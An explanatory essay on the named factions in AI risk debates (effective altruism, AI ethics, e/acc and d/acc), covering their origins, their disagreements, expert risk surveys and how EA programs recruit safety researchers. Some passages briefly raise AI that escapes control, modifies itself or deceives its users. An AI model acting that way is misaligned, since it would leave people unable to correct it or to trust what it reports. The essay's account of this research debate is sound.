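# How Named Factions Shape Research on AI Risk: Effective Altruism, AI Ethics, e/acc and d/acc

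## The factions and what they disagree about

Journalists, officials and researchers often sort the people who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into named factions. These factions are loose coalitions, named by their members or by their opponents. The four names that recur are effective altruism, AI ethics, effective accelerationism (usually written e/acc) and defensive accelerationism (d/acc). AI ethics is a field of research. Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement with close ties to the field of AI safety. The two accelerationisms are mainly political and online.

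A public dispute in March 2023 showed where the factions disagree. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts how other researchers who also work on the risks of AI strongly criticized the letter, objecting that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms that the industry was already causing.

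### Who the factions are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Its early work concerned donations to people in extreme poverty, which remain a core activity. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes how its leading thinkers came to give more weight to future people, and so to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. (Justen works for a journalism center that receives money from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety linked to EA.) Effective altruists who work on AI want advanced systems to stay under human control, and fear a catastrophe that leaves no chance of recovery. Most research on these concerns belongs to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems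 reliable and under control, often with a focus on advanced systems and catastrophe. The field extends beyond EA, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning from outside the movement, supported it in 2023.

AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. The field has its own academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and research bodies such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its researchers fear that automated decisions deepen discrimination, that companies exploit workers and personal data, and that a few firms gain control over everyone else. They want to hold those firms accountable for the harm, and many want the people affected by a system to be able to refuse it altogether.

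Supporters of e/acc want to build AI as fast as possible. The movement formed on Twitter in late 2022, and its founding posts describe faster progress as working with a physical tendency of the universe towards civilizations that capture more energy. Investors such as Marc Andreessen spread a simpler version, in which everything good comes from growth and growth comes from technology. Supporters fear stagnation, and they also fear that governments will use safety rules to extend their power and that large AI companies will use the same rules to shut out small ones. According to Justen, fewer people used the label by the end of 2025 than at its peak in 2024, and a "Tech Right" close to the Trump administration had absorbed much of the movement's outlook.

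The name d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who proposed in November 2023 to speed up technologies that favor defense, decentralization and democracy. Its supporters share e/acc's enthusiasm for invention, but they care which inventions come first. They fear technology that favors attackers or concentrates power. Researchers can work on the technologies d/acc supporters promote without using the name.

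### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics comes from different forecasts. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this is negligible, if not zero, in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues treat this as arguably a root difference because many other disputes depend on it, including how urgent the problem is, how to divide resources, which regulations are proportionate, and whether people who warn of rogue AI are acting in good faith.

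Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those of an audience at Harvard, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. That audience had chosen to attend, and it answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so the gap illustrates how much an estimate depends on who is asked. Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Bengio, and 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.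 However, many experts give no time frame, and they mean different things by "doom".

Some of the spread in risk estimates may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many highly skilled machine learning experts had limited exposure to core safety concepts. More exposure would not necessarily raise their estimates, since people who already worry about AI risk have the most reason to read the literature.

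In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to pinpoint the disagreement. They used several language models together to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into five kinds of premise: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgments. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and looked for premises that could not both be true. On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 pairs of conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% about human relationships. The contradictions on existential risk came mainly from forecasts and claims about causes.

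One of their pairs is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning. LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants at least as capable as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will work like spam filters. He also argues that countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough, and that new techniques spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control of a system that modifies itself would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that humanity would not get a second try. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

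This result has limits. The podcast favors scientific and technical talk, and speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the language models had to infer them. More importantly, the comparison is between optimists and pessimists about extinction. An ethics researcher who thinks the whole subject distracts from surveillance or discrimination disagrees about priorities, and Bristow and colleagues hold that the two research communities do differ in values, whatever probability each assigns to catastrophe.

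The difference in values is clearest on the question of future people. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. The usual argument for it assumes that people's interests count equally no matter when they live. Many more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, so a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh a large benefit today. For example, if a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Bristow and colleagues contrast this mainly utilitarian outlook, which seeks the greatest total benefit, with the prioritarian or egalitarian values common in AI ethics, which direct attention to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. On that view, the expected benefit to hypothetical people is a poor reason to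 delay helping people who face discrimination now.

However, people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since anyone who expects uncontrollable AI within ten years has reason to fear for people alive today. The common labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit badly, because failures of control may do serious harm within a decade and bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future. Some ethics researchers also use the word "existential" differently, applying it to threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

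The factions also disagree about where harm comes from. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto-like text from each of three groups. In the text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organization concerned with extinction, the danger is a sufficiently capable AI itself, which might briefly give governments or companies an advantage but would eventually hold power itself. DAIR's text is about who builds technology, whom it is built for, and who is harmed by it. The AI Now Institute, another organization critical of the industry, also attributes present harms to corporate control of AI. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers frame the problem as one of control, while ethics researchers frame it as one of justice.

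The two groups therefore think about responsibility differently. In the stereotype that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics researchers hold developers responsible because developers could choose otherwise, while safety researchers see developers as caught in a race that no single company can stop. The contrast has weakened since 2023. Justen notes that many in AI safety now also worry about mass unemployment and about companies or governments using AI to concentrate power. In those cases, the harm comes from people who control a system that works as they intend.

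Accelerationists disagree with everyone else, and to some extent with each other, about whether speed is itself good. Supporters of e/acc argue that every year of delay means cures not found and lives not saved. That argument is strong if the technology is safe or if people can correct its failures as they go, but if one failure could be final, a delay that prevents it may be worth a great deal. Supporters of d/acc accept speed only for some technologies. Safety advocates tend to like technology in general but make an exception for the most powerful AI, while many ethics researchers doubt that faster development benefits the people they are concerned about. Opposing "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may well cause catastrophe, is also different from being an accelerationist. An essay in the newsletter Slow Boring argues that most people outside the doom camp doubt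 that AI is as powerful as its makers believe, and that only a handful sincerely want it to replace humanity.

### People who fit no camp, or several

Observers disagree on the number of factions. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) lists three. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a discussion at Harvard in November 2025, also had three sides, represented by an accelerationist, a "safetyist" and a skeptic. Justen describes about five "tribes", two of which are rival groups within the Trump coalition. He leaves out three other candidates because they lack a shared cause or community: academic AI researchers, hawks on China, and people who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity. Bristow and colleagues name e/acc, d/acc, security professionals, regulators, the open-source community, libertarians and several others, and know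 of no attempt to map the full range of factions.

They attribute the untidiness to the many axes along which opinions about AI vary. One person may think that AI will soon do most paid work and also that AI companies threaten democracy. Another might dismiss talk of extinction and still want tight limits on publishing the internal parameters of powerful models. Each opinion may correlate with one faction, but many people hold combinations that belong to none. People in the same faction also differ in political party and nationality. The two research communities share many views, including distrust of technology companies' commitment to responsibility and support for many of the same regulations.

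Surveys of working researchers support this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them to learn whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented their opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reported results from the summer of 2024, apparently from an earlier account of the same survey. It found that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% thought the reverse, which sounds close to accelerationism. But their most common worries were misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), and the first two are standard subjects of AI ethics. The survey predates AI models that reason at length before they reply, so opinions may have changed since.

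Members of the same faction also disagree with each other. Within AI safety, some people regard Anthropic as hypocritical for advancing a technology it calls dangerous. Others think that only a cautious company at the frontier can do the necessary research and press competitors to follow. Belonging to AI safety is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would stop AI development or join it. Bristow and colleagues still worry that the names can become self-fulfilling, because when people sort themselves into exclusive groups, they find it easier to stereotype opponents, and fewer people remain whom both sides trust.

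### Research agendas and the test of influence

A research agenda is the set of problems that a group of researchers considers worth working on and the methods it accepts. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that a field's boundaries matter to its agenda because they affect what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge results, and whom politicians consult as experts. They would define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They find that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but treat those topics as marginal in practice.

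Technical safety researchers work directly on AI systems. In alignment training, developers adjust a model's behavior, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain how it turns an input into an output. Robustness researchers examine whether a model still behaves acceptably when its inputs change or an attacker manipulates them, and dangerous-capability tests measure whether it could, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one proposed method, two AI systems debate an answer and a person judges which one defended its position better.

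None of these techniques inherently belongs to one faction. Interpretability could help expose a model that deceives its users or one that discriminates in ways its outputs do not reveal. A faction's vocabulary or a sympathetic author is therefore weak evidence that the faction produced a piece of research.

A faction shapes research only if people, money, topics or rules would have been different without it. A fellowship changes little if its students would have entered the field anyway, and a grant changes little if another donor would have paid for the same project. A company may study interpretability because customers want to understand its product, and legislators may have their own reasons for adopting a rule that a faction supports. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that narratives about AI can narrow the policies that governments consider. Their comparison of three texts shows what each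 group wrote, but not whether any budget or law would have been different without those texts.

Evidence of a faction's influence has to be indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without effective altruism or e/acc. It can come from changes in hiring or publication soon after a new source of money appeared, from comparison with similar fields where the faction wasn't involved, or from people's accounts of what they would otherwise have done. These accounts are useful but fallible, because both members of a movement and its opponents have reasons to exaggerate its importance.

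## How the names arose in answer to one another

Effective altruism grew out of a charity pledge, and AI ethics grew out of studies of discrimination by software, so neither began as a position in a dispute about AI. From 2022 onwards, people coined new names with a rival in mind. Supporters of fast AI development chose e/acc to mock effective altruism, Buterin offered d/acc as a correction to e/acc, and critics invented names that the people they described had not chosen.

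### Effective altruism and its turn toward AI

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities and found that friends wanted to do the same. Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can that November with 23 members, including the ethicist Peter Singer and the development economist Michael Kremer. Members pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. Within a year the society had 64 members, who had together pledged $21 million.

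The name came two years later, for practical reasons. MacAskill and a fellow student, Ben Todd, had started 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers, and the two groups needed a legal parent organization. They also had no serious word for people like themselves, only the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill recalls that seventeen people chose the term democratically in December 2011, as part of the name Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders did not expect the phrase to catch on with the public. In March 2012, the blogger Jeff Kaufman was still asking what to call the movement. His post *A Name for a Movement?* lists "optimal philanthropy", "efficient charity" and several others, though he slightly preferred "smart giving" or "effective giving". He added in February 2013 that the community had settled on "effective altruism".

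*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) rejects the common story that effective altruists began with malaria nets and drifted towards AI as technology billionaires gave them money. The paper bases this on an analysis of 4,836 texts that the movement's organizations, leaders and members had published online. Ord was already writing with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher most associated with existential risk, in 2004, and worked at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and often came to accept the case for reducing existential risk.

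Gleiberman argues that the movement had a public version, about poverty, and a core version, about AI and the far future, and that leaders used the same words for both. For example, "impartiality" in the public version means that a child's distance from the donor makes no difference to the duty to help. The core version extends this to distance in time, as longtermism does.

The texts are good evidence that leading members took an early interest in AI, but weaker evidence that they planned to mislead, because Gleiberman did not interview members, and people who disagree about the best cause will naturally describe their movement differently. Some remarks do suggest calculation. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group, said that it prioritized the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". MacAskill, however, says that longtermism did not appeal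 to him at first. The idea was probably present from the start and became more influential later, since Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only by 2016.

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, saw the change at the movement's main conference in 2015. He expected talk of malaria nets and cage-free eggs, but AI risk dominated. He wrote in Vox that speculation was diverting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, considers that criticism plainly mistaken, partly because people he met at the conference went on to shape AI research. Their success vindicates the bet that AI would matter, but it has less bearing on whether donors who joined to fight poverty understood what else the movement was for.

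### AI ethics and the dispute at Google

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces AI ethics to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. In one of the best known, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another, from 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care because it used past spending as a measure of need.

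Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results at the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency now called FAccT. The conference gave computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists a common place to publish and a shared view that harm depends on how and where people use a system as well as on the model itself.

Many of these researchers worked inside the industry. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she and the company disagreed over a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The paper warned of the models' environmental cost, of prejudice in their training data, and that readers mistake their fluent text for understanding. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying. Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru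 says the company fired her.

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, in February 2021, and FAccT suspended the company's sponsorship soon afterwards. Gebru founded DAIR that December so that researchers could work without a technology company's money. The field had criticized corporate power before, but it now had a prominent case of a company trying to stop a paper about its own technology. The dispute also helps explain how ethics researchers reacted to the pause letter in 2023. They had already warned about large language models, and some had lost their jobs after doing so, but the letter's supporters presented a different danger as the urgent one.

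### e/acc and d/acc

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" in May 2022, some months before the name gained a following. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the name was a jab at effective altruism, and he later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. "Accelerationism" was an older term associated with the philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as a form of intelligence.

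That summer, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* set out the reasoning. The notes base the tendency to capture more energy on a proposal by the physicist Jeremy England about how matter rearranges itself. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and conclude that people should help it along. On this view, regulation is a mistake because officials understand a complex economy too poorly to steer it, and because limiting what people try reduces the variety from which better technologies emerge. The notes contrast their position with that of "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at any task.

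Even if the universe favors whatever captures the most energy, that is no reason to promote it, just as the tendency of tumors to grow is no reason to help them. The case against central planning doesn't depend on the physics, so supporters could accept one without the other. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds interviewed an investor and an engineer who both used the name e/acc. The investor took it to mean solving present problems with more progress, while the engineer believed that builders of AI carry out the "thermodynamic will of the universe".

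Marc Andreessen gave the movement its most widely read text in October 2023. His 5,200-word *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* uses the phrase "We believe" 113 times, by Fortune's count (2023). Andreessen writes that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but somebody stopped that AI from existing. He also lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas and not bad people, 404 Media reported. The list includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", along with "sustainability" and "trust and safety". Andreessen thus grouped together as enemies two research communities that had spent much of that year criticizing each other. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped at the benefits of AI. The list was probably a poor way to win over doubters, but it gave people who resented any of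 these causes a reason to join.

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who had worked at Google and now ran Extropic, a company developing AI hardware. He posted a photograph under his real name the next day and defended the movement on the Lex Fridman podcast before the end of the month (Fortune, 2023). The exposure brought him more attention, but it also showed that the leading voice of a supposedly leaderless movement had a commercial interest in faster AI.

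Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in late November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto and partly in reply to it. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could replace humanity as the most capable kind of mind. He changed the "e" in "e/acc" to a "d". One of the meanings he gave the "d" was "differential", which refers to developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, an idea already familiar to effective altruists.

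Buterin wanted members of other factions to feel welcome in d/acc. He told e/acc supporters that it was a more selective version of their own view, and effective altruists that it was close to a new name for something they already believed. He made similar appeals to libertarians, public health advocates and blockchain developers.

Vitalik Buterin's second essay on d/acc, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), considers what to do if powerful AI arrives before the defenses are ready. He proposes legal liability for people who build or use dangerous systems. If that is not enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Few supporters of e/acc would accept this limit, so on this question d/acc is closer to AI safety than to e/acc, the movement from which it took its suffix.

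### Names given by opponents

Supporters of e/acc call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both words as ways to dismiss people who identify risks. The labels also conflate a forecast ("doomer") with a policy ("decel"), though a person can hold one without the other. Some heads of AI companies warn of extinction while building more powerful systems, and some people who want to slow AI down worry about jobs or privacy.

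The reaction to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 shows how the names can mislead. Several board members had ties to effective altruism, and within hours an e/acc supporter called the decision the first attack by "doomer" terrorists. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part and that the board mainly worried that Altman was concentrating power and escaping oversight. One anonymous source isn't enough to establish the board's motives, but later reports that employees had complained of Altman's dishonesty lend this account some support. The factional explanation had spread before any of this was public.

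Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, both critics of effective altruism, use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to transcend human biology, build minds greater than human ones or spread intelligence through space. Rationalism here means an online community whose members try to reason without bias and have long worried about AI.

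In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies form one bundle, partly because the same people founded or moved between many of the groups. They also trace the groups to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres find that the modern groups rank people by intelligence, as eugenicists did, and believe that technology will bring either utopia or extinction. They argue that this belief drives the race to build AGI, because people who expect AGI to determine the outcome want to build it themselves. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a narrow, defined purpose, since nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

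Their evidence of overlapping membership is strong for effective altruism. Gleiberman found, for instance, that Pablo Stafforini founded the Argentine chapter of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and later worked as MacAskill's research assistant. The claim about race and intelligence is harder to assess because a few writers' statements may not represent thousands of members.

The main objection is that a shared history does not show that the movements share aims. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed statistical methods that researchers now use to measure discrimination, and nobody concludes that those researchers are eugenicists. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, replied in 2023 that the acronym TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out the movements' egalitarian strands. Gebru and Torres can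 answer that their case also rests on what prominent members believe today, but they then need evidence of each group's present beliefs, which the history cannot provide.

E/acc is not one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle, but Torres told Dodds that its quarrel with effective altruism was "a family dispute" that left out the questions AI ethicists ask about discrimination and the environment. Both movements expect AGI and reason about the future on a cosmic scale. Yet the e/acc notes explicitly reject transhumanism for its attachment to the human form, and the two movements take opposite positions on whether to restrict advanced AI. The bundle is therefore useful for explaining where their assumptions came from but a poor guide to what they will support.

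### How a name becomes a faction

The accelerationist cases suggest a rough sequence in how these factions form. People first identify a rival they can describe in a phrase. The New Atlantis observes that e/acc's supporters were clearer about what they opposed than about what they wanted, and Buterin defined d/acc largely by its difference from e/acc. A short tag then makes joining almost effortless. Anyone could add "e/acc" to a Twitter profile, and readers recognized it at once. Prominent adopters such as Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, brought an audience that a pseudonymous account could not have reached alone.

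E/acc's vagueness lets it keep growing. In an informal Twitter poll, its supporters split about evenly between left and right, and its founders said they supported work on alignment even while their followers mocked the people who do it. Effective altruism's vagueness was partly deliberate, because MacAskill wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could endorse but that was still precise enough to help them do more good.

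Effective altruism fits the sequence less well. Its early opponents were ineffective charities, which hardly responded, and pledging a tenth of one's income is a serious commitment. In return, the movement gained lasting organizations, forums and training programs. When Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, looked for allies in e/acc, he found no conferences or foundations. Adopting the e/acc label takes no commitment, so it is also easy to drop, which may be one reason fewer people used it by the end of 2025. AI ethics fits the sequence worst. It became a field through studies and a conference, and it looks like a faction mainly to outsiders or in its disputes with companies and with AI safety.

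### Why some people refuse a label

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism and thought it somewhat outdated. Outsiders often apply it to the company anyway, and the company does have ties to the movement. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, a leading charity evaluator in the movement, and led Open Philanthropy. At the 2015 conference, Matthews met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of its AI model, Claude.

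People who worry about AI risk can have honest reasons not to call themselves effective altruists. They may fear that AI will escape control but not share the movement's views on charity, animals or future generations, which the label implies. The label also associates them with the conduct of others, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, who was the movement's most famous donor until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 and whom a jury later convicted of fraud. It has become politically riskier as well. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials now attack effective altruism by name.

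These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because someone who has changed their mind and someone who is protecting a company will say much the same thing. Some effective altruists resent the distancing and think former allies have gone from not mentioning the movement to disparaging it. Some donors, by contrast, call themselves effective altruists but care only about global poverty and have little to do with the movement's organizations. Counting members by what people call themselves would include those donors and leave out Amodei.

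## How factions recruit researchers

Effective altruists have built a route that can take a student from a first conversation about AI risk to a paid research job. The other factions have nothing as organized. AI ethics researchers train mostly at universities and advocacy groups, and e/acc and d/acc mainly attract programmers and company founders.

### From first contact to first job

In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 17.9% had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact and 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organization. Among the most recent recruits, 80,000 Hours accounted for almost a quarter. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers, who most often mentioned their schools or two programs for school students, Leaf and Non-Trivial. Leaf collected the data from its own participants, so its prominence is unsurprising.

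At university, newcomers can join a student group and read books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Shazeda Ahmed, who researches the AI safety community, calls these books part of its canon in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The student groups also introduce members to fellowships, short intensive courses and people who work at AI companies.

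80,000 Hours advises people on which problem to work on, comparing problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Ahmed recalls that it used to present AI safety as neglected because many people worked on ethics and hardly anyone on existential risk. She thinks money has since made that argument obsolete. The organization also lists jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and government agencies. In the 2024 survey, 59.2% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than named any other influence. The figure is 53.2% when people whom 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey are excluded.

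Web forums let newcomers show their ability before they have credentials. Researchers post unreviewed work on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site, and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, and get quick responses. The Alignment Forum's founders, quoted on the EA Forum, wanted to help with "the onboarding of new researchers and contributors". Yet according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Researchers can earn that trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

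Many newcomers also take a course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, and then apply for a mentored fellowship. The best-known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. For its 12-week program in summer 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $15,000, computing worth $12,000, housing, and an office in Berkeley or London. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. MATS used language models to screen and score the applications, about 600 people advanced, and mentors then ranked those who wanted to work with them.

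After the fellowship, some people find jobs at nonprofits or AI companies, others get grants to do independent research, and a few start organizations. In its advertising, MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the program. One contributor to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was less enthusiastic about fellowships in general, and thought that most serve as internships for AI companies.

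The route into AI safety is designed for researchers, even though the field also needs managers, policy specialists and communicators. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that research fellowships now filter candidates for these other jobs too, which further raises the status of research. Effective altruism also encourages its members to recruit. *Now what?*, a post on LessWrong, jokes about the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two similar people has doubled their impact. The post points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the research. The argument also favors recruits who resemble existing members.

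### Ahmed and colleagues' study

The main academic study of this system is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from CITP, a center at Princeton, published in 2024. They studied how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had become a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived grant program of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They also examined 80,000 Hours and other sites where the community works, and Ahmed has interviewed many of its members. CITP describes a companion project on what alignment researchers do at work.

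The study identifies four channels that sustain the community:

- **Online community-building.** Career advisers and web forums help people find both jobs and others who share their concerns.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. An early date gives a student a reason to change plans immediately.
- **Research papers.** Authors often share work on forums without peer review, so a newcomer can read it and build on it within days.
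- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor offers money for good answers to a question it has chosen, which can attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

The channels reinforce each other. A forecast on a forum may persuade someone to ask for career advice, and a prize may pay for that person's first paper. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that many seemed to want a community where they could discuss their worries without stigma. Since 2019 she had met people who wore clothes with the movement's logo but did not call themselves effective altruists, saying they merely liked the community.

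The study describes well how the community works, but it is weaker evidence of how much of AI safety belongs to that community. The Future Fund supported effective altruist causes, so a study that starts from its grants will find many effective altruists. The study also deliberately avoids examining AI ethics in depth, which leaves open how unusual these practices are, since other academic fields also have mentors, prizes and informal networks. The paper appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry, along with work by Torres, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* recounts, but people inside the field describe much the same steps.

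### How many people enter and how many stay

A 2025 count found about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety research and about 500 in related work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 and 100. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which uses the 2025 figures, puts annual growth at 21% for technical staff and 30% for those in related work. Growing from 100 to 500 in three years would take about 70% a year, so the 2022 estimate of 100 probably missed many people.

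The 2025 count is probably too low as well, because it covers organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety and omits many researchers in universities and companies. 80,000 Hours includes more of these researchers and estimates "several thousand people", according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. But the count of policy and advocacy staff includes the AI Now Institute, which is closer to AI ethics. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend partly on who is counted.

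Fellowships are large relative to these numbers. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half the number of technical staff in the 2025 count.

MATS has trained more than 450 people, and it says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. An earlier survey shows how uncertain such a figure can be when many alumni don't reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents worked on alignment or control, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni from the first four programs, had replied. This means that about 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they did this work. The true share was 36% if none of the nonrespondents worked in the field, and 90% if all of them did. It was probably somewhere between, since people who have left a field have less reason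 to answer questions about it.

A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns in its analysis that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper bound. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The résumé, connections and reference are most valuable to someone who stays in the same field, so they may help keep people there.

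Even a perfect survey would not show MATS's effect, because the program chooses people who already want to work on AI safety and can do so, and many would have found another way in. BlueDot's courses are less selective, and the EA Crux Project reports that 37% of the 2022 cohort now work full-time in AI safety. The gap between that and MATS's 80% may come mostly from whom each program admits. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as the 63 or so on the summer 2026 waiting list.

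It is also unclear which jobs count as staying in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. Two were helping to train new models at Anthropic, and one of those two was also working on alignment. The third was at a "def/acc" startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

### Who the recruits are

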